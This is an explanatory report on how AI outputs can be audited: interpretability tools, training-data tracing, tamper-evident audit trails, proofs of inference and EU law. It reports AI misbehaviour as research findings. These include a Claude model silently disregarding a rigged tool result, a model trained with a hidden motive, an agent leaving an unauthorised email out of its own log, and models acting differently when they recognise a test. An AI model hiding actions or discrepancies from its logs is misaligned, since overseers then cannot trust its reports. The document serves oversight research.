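A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the description was no better than guessing the average. The pairs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. An ordinary log would contain both numbers but no explanation for the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure, and an attribution graph supported this account.

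The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. An auditor can catch such errors by checking the context, but there is no equivalent check for a false claim about the model's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

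Šekrst and Geld argue, more fundamentally, that accurate recovery doesn't show that a description is true. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the customer is angry" whenever the context contained an expired tariff. The reconstructor could learn to recover the right activation from that sentence, and the pair would score well even though no customer was angry.

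Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by translating the descriptions into French. This reduced the recovery score only slightly, so the information didn't depend on the exact wording. But the test can't show whether the descriptions are true, because translation preserves false claims. Their experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence of accuracy. When Claude was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description of one activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments can connect an internal state to the output, but argue that they don't establish whether that state is, for example, a belief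 or just a tendency to produce certain words.

An auditor often only needs to know whether something in the context caused a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied this question on Qwen3-8B. They gave it 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to check whether it was the cause. Another model then tried to determine whether the square had caused the mistake from a description of the activation at the square.

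Performance on this test improved early in the verbaliser's training and then levelled off. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one didn't help either, although it did on some other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different context. A short final stage of training that penalised false claims did make them less common, but applying the penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague.

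The method also takes a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of the bank's run at a single layer would take about a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Jointly training the pair for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

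### Tracing an answer to training data

If the bank's model had produced "no fee" from patterns in its weights, an auditor might want to find the document it had learned this from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the training data of OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes all their training data. The largest of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

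1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, judged by their length and the rarity of their words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how closely they match the question and answer.

The tool needs only about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length, because it searches an index that its developers sorted in advance.

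A match doesn't prove where an answer came from, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the answer. The words "early repayment carries no fee" probably appear on many banks' websites, and the search might return ten of those pages at random. It could return the same pages even if the model had taken its answer from the tariff in the context.

The search can also miss a source that the model reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source, because every new name interrupted the match.

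Influence functions address the causal question more directly by estimating how much each training example affected an output. Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for training data of this size.

Word-for-word search needs the complete training data, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers publish that data. Developers of closed models could run such searches themselves, but the results might expose copyrighted text or personal information.

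### The same answer by two internal paths

Two runs could have the same context and the same answer but differ in the computation between them. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, constructed such a case to test whether the generated text could preserve evidence of that computation.

Belay's models receive four numbers and have to compute two intermediate states before the answer. In one example the numbers are 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the first state is the sum of the first three, 4. Belay ran the model once normally and once after replacing this state with 12. In the table, "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16.

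| Step | Normal run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 4 | 12 |
| Second state: (5 × first state + 1) mod 16 | 21 mod 16 = 5 | 61 mod 16 = 13 |
| Answer: second state mod 8 | 5 | 5 |

Adding 8 to the first state always adds 8 to the second (mod 16), and the last step removes the difference. A record of the prompt and answer would therefore be the same for both runs.

Software that Belay assumes is trustworthy recorded the states as the model used them and added a code computed with a secret key, so that a verifier could detect later changes. The first state then influenced the wording of short reports that accompanied the answer. At each of 24 places in the text, a program chose among eight interchangeable words, such as "Here", "Now" and "Presently", and the state made four of them slightly more likely. A detector combined the evidence from eight reports and compared it with the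 patterns for all 16 possible states.

The method worked for all 128 pairs of runs in a public test and all 128 in a second test that Belay had kept sealed. He got the same results with two kinds of model, one with 12,648 weights and the other with 546,088. Qwen3-8B has about 15,000 times as many weights as the larger one. Belay also designed both models so that every answer had to pass through the two states.

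Belay then trained three models on the answers alone, without the intermediate states. All three answered every test question correctly. He searched for the first intermediate state at 20 places in one of them, using simple classifiers trained on its activations. The best classifier identified the state 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. This was below the standard he had set in advance, so he went no further. He had all the weights and activations of a tiny model that performed a known calculation, but he didn't find the state. It may have been present in a form that his classifiers couldn't detect, or the model may have solved the problem another way.

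The wording is useful mainly when a text circulates without its record. Belay acknowledges that a separate, authenticated record of the state would be simpler and stronger wherever someone can store one.

The two paths existed only because Belay changed the state by hand. In an ordinary model, the weights and the recorded text determine the path, apart from rounding differences, although someone who recomputed it might not be able to interpret it.

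How the model reached its answer doesn't matter to the bank's customer, because the answer was false regardless. But it could matter a great deal to someone whose loan application a model had refused, because the output would be "declined" whether the refusal depended on her income or her nationality.

### Five separate obstacles

The obstacles to examining a model's internals have different remedies.

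| Obstacle | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Outsiders cannot compute the activations | The developer runs the tests or admits assessors |
| Scale | One short answer can involve hundreds of millions of numbers | Examine only disputed runs |
| Cost | Graphs take hours of skilled work, and verbalisers need training | More money and automation |
| Security | Nobody can recall a leaked copy of the weights, and training data may include personal details | Supervised access on the developer's own systems |
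| Lack of understanding | Most attempts at an attribution graph give no satisfying explanation | Further research |

Open weights remove the first obstacle, lack of access. Anthropic (2025) has released software that makes attribution graphs for popular open models, so a bank that runs such a model could try the method itself. A court might order the developer of a closed model to grant access, but the developer couldn't supply an explanation that researchers don't yet know how to find.

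### Whether an audit needs the internals

Supporters of inside access argue that behaviour and paperwork can look normal while the underlying computation is not. Belay expects this to matter more as models take on tasks whose results people can't easily check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that supports the case for inside access. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor then had to find the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could read descriptions of the model's activations, and in less than 3 per cent without them, even with other interpretability tools.

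The evidence for relying on process records comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). In the study, an AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. A full investigation of this kind cost about one to two dollars and didn't require access to the model's activations.

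Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations could help predict the results of such edits. Given a transcript and a proposed edit, a predictor estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools, which included sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, made these predictions more accurate than the transcript alone did. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

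Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases where researchers used a natural language autoencoder to explain odd behaviour, including the rigged tool. They report that another model could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. The autoencoder can still be useful, because an auditor has to find out which of several plausible guesses is right.

These experiments cover only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain. Karvonen and colleagues accept that interpretability tools are most valuable where no such change is available, such as when judging whether a model behaved well because it recognised a safety test. They regard the tools' failure on the easier cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

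The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Disputes over a fee, a citation or a refused loan usually concern how something in the context affected the output. If the lender had saved the model's context, an investigator could change the applicant's nationality, run the model several times and see whether the refusals stopped. This test requires a working copy of the model and a good record, but the investigator doesn't need to understand the model's activations. A hidden motive affects the model as a whole, and the records of ordinary runs may contain no sign of it. The case for access to internals is much stronger when looking for hidden motives, even though current tools usually fail.

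### Access for a few assessors

Developers can also give a few outsiders access that they refuse to everyone else. OpenAI has arranged for independent evaluators to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. This testing lets the evaluators study the models' behaviour before release, but doesn't by itself give them the weights or activations.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, which readers can't check.

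Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators such access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

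Giving a few assessors access to a model's internals reduces the security risk, because the developer doesn't have to release its weights publicly. But everyone else then has to rely on those assessors, and the company they are assessing partly controls their access and what they publish. Even expert assessors can't remove the last obstacle in the table, because they have the same imperfect interpretability tools as other researchers.

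Assessors of this kind study the risks of whole models and companies, so they are unlikely to examine a €200 fee. But they might help with a serious dispute over a model the developer had withdrawn from sale. If the developer had kept the weights and the lender had saved the context, an assessor could rerun the refused loan application with a different nationality, without the developer having to give the lender the weights.

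## How audit trails are kept unaltered, complete and true

An assessor who reruns a refused loan application has to assume that the lender saved the context the model actually received. The lender has a motive to alter that record, because evidence of discrimination could make it lose a court case. The bank in the dispute over the €200 fee has a similar but smaller motive. Their records are much better evidence if they can't alter them unnoticed.

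An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, built so that people other than the system's engineers can detect later changes. An ordinary log is whatever a program records as it runs, mainly to help engineers find faults. Engineers can usually edit it, and many systems delete it after a few weeks.

### What belongs in the trail

Ojewale and colleagues would start the trail when a model is chosen, long before a customer's first query, and continue it through testing, release and any incidents. Besides technical events, such as a new prompt template or a return to an earlier version, they include three kinds of human decision. An approval authorises an action, such as a release. A waiver permits a temporary or limited departure from a normal control. In an attestation, someone confirms a fact, for example that a licence allows the use of a dataset. Each entry names the person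 responsible and gives the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

An invented trail for the bank might include these entries:

| Date (2026) | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Risk committee approves the assistant, provided staff update its index within one day of a tariff change | Approval |
| 5 June | Head of IT extends the limit to seven days while the bank moves its servers | Waiver |
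| 8 June | Bank issues the 2026 tariff | Document change |
| 10 June | Assistant answers a customer from the 2025 tariff | Output |
| 12 June | Staff rebuild the index with the 2026 tariff | Configuration change |

Without the waiver, an auditor would conclude that staff had missed the deadline by three days. Under the waiver they met it, so the auditor would instead ask whether the head of IT had the authority to relax the committee's condition. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail records the order of events, not their causes, so the entries above don't establish that the server move delayed the index.

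Audit trails for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, need further entries. Wee (2026) argues in *Trust by design* that organisations have to verify an agent's chain of actions, its use of tools and the permissions people have delegated to it. If the bank's assistant can issue refunds and an employee clicks "approve", a trail that records only the click doesn't show whether the refund was €200 or €20,000. The entry also needs the amount, the account and the permission that covered the refund.

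*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks each tool request on a separate machine from the agent. The system records every decision there, including refusals, so a malfunctioning agent can't edit the record of what it tried to do.

### Detecting changes

The usual way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

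hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n).

A toy version of the hash chain reduces each of the last three entries in the bank's trail to the year of its tariff (26, 25 and 26). Starting from zero, it calculates each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the year and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Year | Original hash | Hash if someone changes 25 to 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
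| 8 June: bank issues tariff | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 June: assistant answers | 25 | 07 | 08 |
| 12 June: staff rebuild index | 26 | 75 | 82 |

Suppose an employee edits the second entry so that the assistant appears to have used the 2026 tariff. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets 08, but the trail still contains 07. If the employee also changes the 07 to 08, the mismatch appears in the third entry, where the auditor gets 82 instead of 75.

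Real systems use a much stronger function, commonly SHA-256. With the toy function, it is easy to find two entries that give the same result, such as 25 and 125, but nobody has published a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Hash chains take little computing time. In tests of AuditWeave, Nakrani found that recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add it to a plain list. That is 93 times as long, but a single processor core could record about 44,600 events per second, far more than a typical AI application needs. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an event, and the check detected the change every time. These trials confirm that the software works as designed, but they don't include an attacker who recalculates the hashes.

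If the employee controls the whole file, they can change the year and replace both later hashes, so that the chain ends in 82 and passes every check. An auditor can detect this only if someone outside the employee's control kept the original final hash, 75. Depositing a hash with an outside party is called anchoring. Both Nakrani and *aiAuthZ* acknowledge that their chains need anchoring to protect against a full rewrite.

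A busy service would normally anchor entries in batches, using a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries it calculates

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)),

where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the entries. If the customer's entry is c, the bank can prove that it belongs to the batch by giving her d and H(a, b). She recalculates the root from these and compares it with the anchored one, without seeing anyone else's conversation. Each doubling of the batch adds only one hash to the proof, so a million entries need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which 3 kilobytes of proof were enough for a log of 80 million events. Building the trees is fast too. A system for small devices in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification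 for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) processed more than 130,000 log entries per second.

The outside party can be a timestamp authority, which signs the root together with the current time. Its signature is evidence that the root existed by then, so the bank can't invent an entry in August and pass it off as part of a batch from June. But the bank could prepare two versions of its trail on the same day, have both timestamped and later choose the more convenient one.

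A transparency service makes this harder by keeping a public list that people can add to but nobody should be able to delete from. Anyone can ask the service to prove that today's list extends yesterday's. According to *Right to History*, Certificate Transparency already protects billions of website security certificates this way. If the bank published both versions of its trail, an auditor could see both.

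How often the operator anchors its trail also affects how long someone has to rewrite it. AILEX's *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, has three levels. The lowest requires a signed hash chain but no anchoring. The middle level requires daily anchoring, and the highest requires hourly anchoring and a transparency service. At the middle level, if the bank anchored its trail at midnight, an employee who noticed the wrong answer at 10 a.m. would have 14 hours to rewrite the day's entries.

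### Missing entries

A hash chain remains valid when its last entry is deleted. If the bank removed the entry for 12 June, its toy chain would end with 07 and every remaining hash would be correct. An auditor would no longer see that the index had been out of date for four days. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has removed entries from the end, but this works only if the auditor knows the expected final hash or number of entries.

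An anchor supplies that information for any entry that existed when the operator made the deposit, but it doesn't help if the software never recorded the event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system with hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain anchoring, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

AILEX's proposal tries to catch missing entries by requiring exactly one outcome for every attempt:

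attempts = successes + refusals + errors.

If the bank's trail contains 1,000 attempts, 940 answers, 35 refusals and 24 errors, the outcomes add up to 999 and one is missing. Each outcome also has to identify its attempt, because the totals can match even when one attempt has two outcomes and another has none. The rule is good at catching crashes and careless deletions, but AILEX overstates it as a guarantee against selective logging. A bank that deleted the customer's question along with the answer, or never logged either, would have 999 attempts and 999 outcomes.

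Detecting an event that the operator left out of the log requires a record from another source. Zhao (2026) gives a simple proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose that in one case an agent sends two emails, both with permission, and in another it also sends a third without permission but leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can establish that every email had permission, even if the log is signed or anchored.

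Zhao also reports a test from *Hearsay*, a 2026 paper by Dai and colleagues. The software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity, and the researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries. Checks of the chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The test was small and used planted faults, but its result is consistent with the proof.

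Zhao's main example is an invented firm that states, "a person approves every external email." To make this testable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Before each one was sent, a signed-in person must have given permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The auditor compares the agent's own log with two others, one from the server that issues permissions and one from the gateway that every outgoing email passes through.

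| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment | The email met the policy |
| tx-23 | Someone clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the complete permissions log contains no permission | The email broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log lists no permission, and the firm has lost the permissions log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from an account that the agent shares with people, but the agent's signed log omits it | Undecidable |

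The email tx-23 alone disproves the firm's claim, provided the permissions log is complete. Proving the claim would be much harder, because the auditor would have to match every email at the gateway to a permission. For tx-31, Zhao treats the lost log as a record-keeping failure but not as proof that the email lacked permission.

The bank could use the same method for refunds. If its payment system recorded 41 refunds from the assistant's account in June and the assistant's trail contained 40, the auditor would know that one was missing. The method is weaker for plain answers, which may leave no trace outside the bank's software except on the customer's screen. It also depends on the second record being independent. Zhao accepts a gateway run by another team in the same firm, which is reasonable protection against a faulty agent or a dishonest engineer, but much less so if the firm's management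 wants to hide something.

### False entries

If a programming error made the bank's software record the newest tariff as the source of every answer, whichever version the model had received, the entry for 10 June would name the 2026 tariff. The chain would be intact, the root would be anchored on time and every attempt would have an outcome, but the entry would be false. Nakrani's guarantees rest on the assumption that the software records events accurately.

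A digital signature identifies who made a statement. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that text. If the head of IT signs "index checked on 9 June" without checking it, the signature is still valid even though the statement is false. But the head of IT can't easily deny having made the statement, which gives people a reason to be careful about what they sign. A signature is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with no stake in the dispute. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, dismisses a model provider's signed receipt as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

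Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the operator. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer can compare this hash with the published program's hash, and the program can sign its inputs and outputs. The model runs only once, so this should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof.

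The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead. Song lists the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to leaks as points that could fail, and says the method isn't available on every kind of AI chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the manufacturer's guarantee for Nvidia's H100 processor doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because the operator often has the machine in its own building.

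### Proofs of a model's calculation

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model computed a particular output, without requiring trust in the hardware or the operator. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash of them. After a run, it produces a proof that those weights turned the given context into the given text. If the proof reveals nothing else, not even the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

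The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Suppose a provider multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, and states that the result is C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr.

For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C will almost never pass. Proof systems apply more elaborate versions of this idea to every step of the model. They typically derive the random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose numbers that would let a wrong result pass.

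Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite two older systems. A compiler by Chen and colleagues took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The other, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. At 803 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. This probably overestimates the time needed to check a finished text, because one pass can cover many tokens at once. But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model.

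By November the overhead of proving an output had fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove the output of a model with 400 billion weights, of which about 16 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Song reports a similar range and explains that the baseline is the time an ordinary server takes to read the same text. Generating text is slower than reading it, so the multiple would be smaller for a long answer.

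*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another system from the same month. It proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 US cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

| System | Model's weights | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' compiler | 7 billion | One token | 2,646 seconds |
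| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment |
| FlashProve | 400 billion (16 billion active) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

These rows differ in hardware and in what the proofs cover. In Solberg's comparison, which adjusts for model size and number of tokens, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for 10,000 answers a day would cost the bank about $640 a day. The bank could instead request proofs only for disputed answers.

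FlashProve and Sable make different compromises to reach these speeds. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. That could be enough for the word "no" in "Early repayment carries no fee", but only if the software always picked the most probable word, because FlashProve doesn't check random draws. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random draws and where the model stopped. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them could reveal a closed model's weights. A proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check.

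Both systems prove what a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic computed, because ordinary rounding varies too much from run to run. In Solberg's tests, this version's most probable token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. If the bank's supplier ran the ordinary model in June, a proof about the whole-number version wouldn't show what the ordinary one did. The supplier would have to serve the whole-number version from the start.

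Song's alternative leaves the ordinary model in place and checks a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6. The reported test of one version took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

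A spot check takes much less computation than a full proof, but gives the customer less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider puts all the intermediate numbers of a run into a Merkle tree. The verifier then requests and checks the numbers along a path through the model. Anchuri and colleagues report that committing to a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same 7-billion-weight model. A provider that altered only a few numbers might escape a single check, though probably not hundreds of them.

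A proof about the model doesn't cover the rest of the system. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover the computation of a single model run, so a dishonest provider could still invent the result of a tool call. Song also excludes the truth of tool results. A proof, like a replay, doesn't check the context either, so it couldn't show that the 2025 tariff had expired.

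### Who should hold the trail

No single party sees everything that happened to the customer's question.

| Party | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, server settings, full reasoning | The bank's approvals, the history of the tariff, the final message on the customer's screen |
| Bank | Context, search index, approvals, final message | Weights, server settings, full reasoning |
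| Customer | Her question, the reply, her contract and the bill | Almost everything else |

Ojewale and colleagues suggest linking the separate trails instead of merging them. The provider would give the bank a signed pointer to its own entry for the run, and a few harmless details such as the model version and some hashes. The bank would store the pointer in its trail. An auditor could later confirm that the two entries belonged together, and would need to see the provider's confidential data only if the dispute depended on it. Ojewale and colleagues also mention a shared ledger run by a neutral organisation. This would be easier to search, but another organisation would hold sensitive records, and everyone would depend on it to stay in business and keep the records safe.

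Each party could reasonably keep its own records and exchange signed hashes with the other during the run. If the bank signed a hash of the context it sent and the provider signed a hash of the context it received, neither could later swap the 2025 tariff for the 2026 one unless the other cooperated. The timestamp authority or transparency service would hold only Merkle roots, so it wouldn't need to see any conversations.

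The bank could also give the customer a receipt with the text of the exchange, its signature and, once it had anchored the batch, the short Merkle proof. She could prove what the assistant told her even if the bank deleted its copy. She wouldn't have to understand the cryptography, because an ombudsman or a lawyer's expert could check it. The receipt would cost almost nothing to produce. Few customers would think to keep one, so the bank would do better to email it automatically.

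A receipt doesn't include the retrieved passages or the waiver of 5 June. The customer still depends on the bank for those, and anchoring can't stop the bank from refusing to hand them over or saying that it has lost the file. The anchored root would show that a batch of entries had existed, but nobody could recover the entries from it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat access control as a separate problem, and recommend recording who inspects the trail and when.

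## What a person needs to challenge an output

If a bank loses or withholds its audit trail, a customer's dispute becomes harder, by an amount that depends on what she is disputing. She can object to an input (the facts or documents the system used), a rule (the policy behind the result), the output itself, or its use (what the bank did with it). A challenge is an objection on any of these grounds, made to someone with the power to correct the problem.

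| Ground | The bank customer's objection | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Your assistant used last year's tariff" | The retrieved passage, with its version and date |
| Rule | "My contract doesn't allow a fee for early repayment" | Her contract and the current tariff |
| Output | "Your assistant told me repayment was free" | The reply as she saw it, its date and the tariff that applied |
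| Use | "You let me rely on an answer that nobody had checked" | The bank's review policy and a log of whether an employee saw the answer |

Even a complete generation record would not help with her objection to the rule, because the current tariff never entered the context and nothing else in the run bears on whether the fee is valid. Her objection to the output is probably her best route to a refund, because she doesn't have to show why the assistant was wrong. If she had no screenshot and the bank argued that she had misread a correct answer, a 2025 tariff in the saved context would make her account much more believable.

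A loan applicant rejected by a model is in a worse position than the customer who could compare "no fee" with her bill, because "declined" gives the applicant nothing to check. The lender may have used the wrong figure for her income, applied an unlawful rule to correct figures, or let an employee treat a rough score as final. She doesn't know what to object to until she learns which of these happened.

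### Records and explanations

A generation record and an explanation serve different purposes. For the bank's answer, the record might include the index version, three passages with their hashes, a temperature of 0.5 and a seed of 1207. An expert could reconstruct the run from this. An explanation for the customer could read: "Our assistant used the 2025 tariff, which had expired. The tariff for your loan charges one per cent. If you repaid because of our answer, you can ask our complaints team to refund the fee."

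The customer can act on the explanation without help, but she can't tell whether it is true, because the bank's complaints team might have guessed. Someone else can use the record to check it. An explanation also has to include facts that no record of the run contains, such as the right tariff and where to send a complaint.

### What European law requires a company to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had to decide what this means in practice. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet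 Austria. Dun & Bradstreet Austria didn't adequately explain the result or why it couldn't.

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that a company could state how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

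An invented lender shows the difference. It calculates

score = 300 + (monthly income in euros / 10) − 40 × (missed payments),

and accepts anyone with a score of at least 450. An applicant has an income of €2,000 and, according to the lender's data, two missed payments. Her score is 300 + 200 − 80 = 420, so the lender refuses her. With one missed payment she would have scored 460 and got the loan.

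Many applicants would learn little from the formula. But if the lender writes "We counted two missed payments, and with one we would have accepted you", an applicant who has missed only one payment knows that the lender's data are wrong and that the error decided the result. The lender could instead write, just as truthfully, that she would have been accepted with an income of €2,300, but that alone would not reveal the mistake. The list of data used therefore matters as much as the comparison.

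A language model that reads loan applications has no such formula, so the lender would be guessing if it made a statement of this kind without rerunning the saved context with one missed payment instead of two. If the model refused her in 45 of 50 runs with two missed payments and in 10 of 50 with one, the second missed payment clearly mattered.

#### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would expose their methods, and even short ones can. In the invented example, applicants with two missed payments need a monthly income of €2,300, and those with one need €1,900. A competitor with both figures could work out that the lender treats a missed payment like €400 less in income.

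Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that normally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This division of labour is sensible, because an applicant can't judge whether a secret is real without seeing it. It also takes time. In a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, the Austrian court sent its questions to Luxembourg in 2022 and received the answer in 2025. According to Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, the procedure will probably put a further burden on supervisory authorities and raise questions about when companies should consult them.

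The right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, extended this to credit scores that one company calculates and another "draws strongly" on when it decides whether to make or end a contract. A refused loan could easily qualify, but a chatbot's wrong statement about a fee probably doesn't, because it isn't a decision about the customer.

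### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The system in the refused applicant's case would normally count as high-risk, but an assistant that only answers questions about fees probably wouldn't.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article doesn't mention helping someone contest a result. It lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a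 match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

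Article 86 gives a person the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions an employee makes based on a system's output, so the lender couldn't avoid it by having someone click "decline". It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right, and excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

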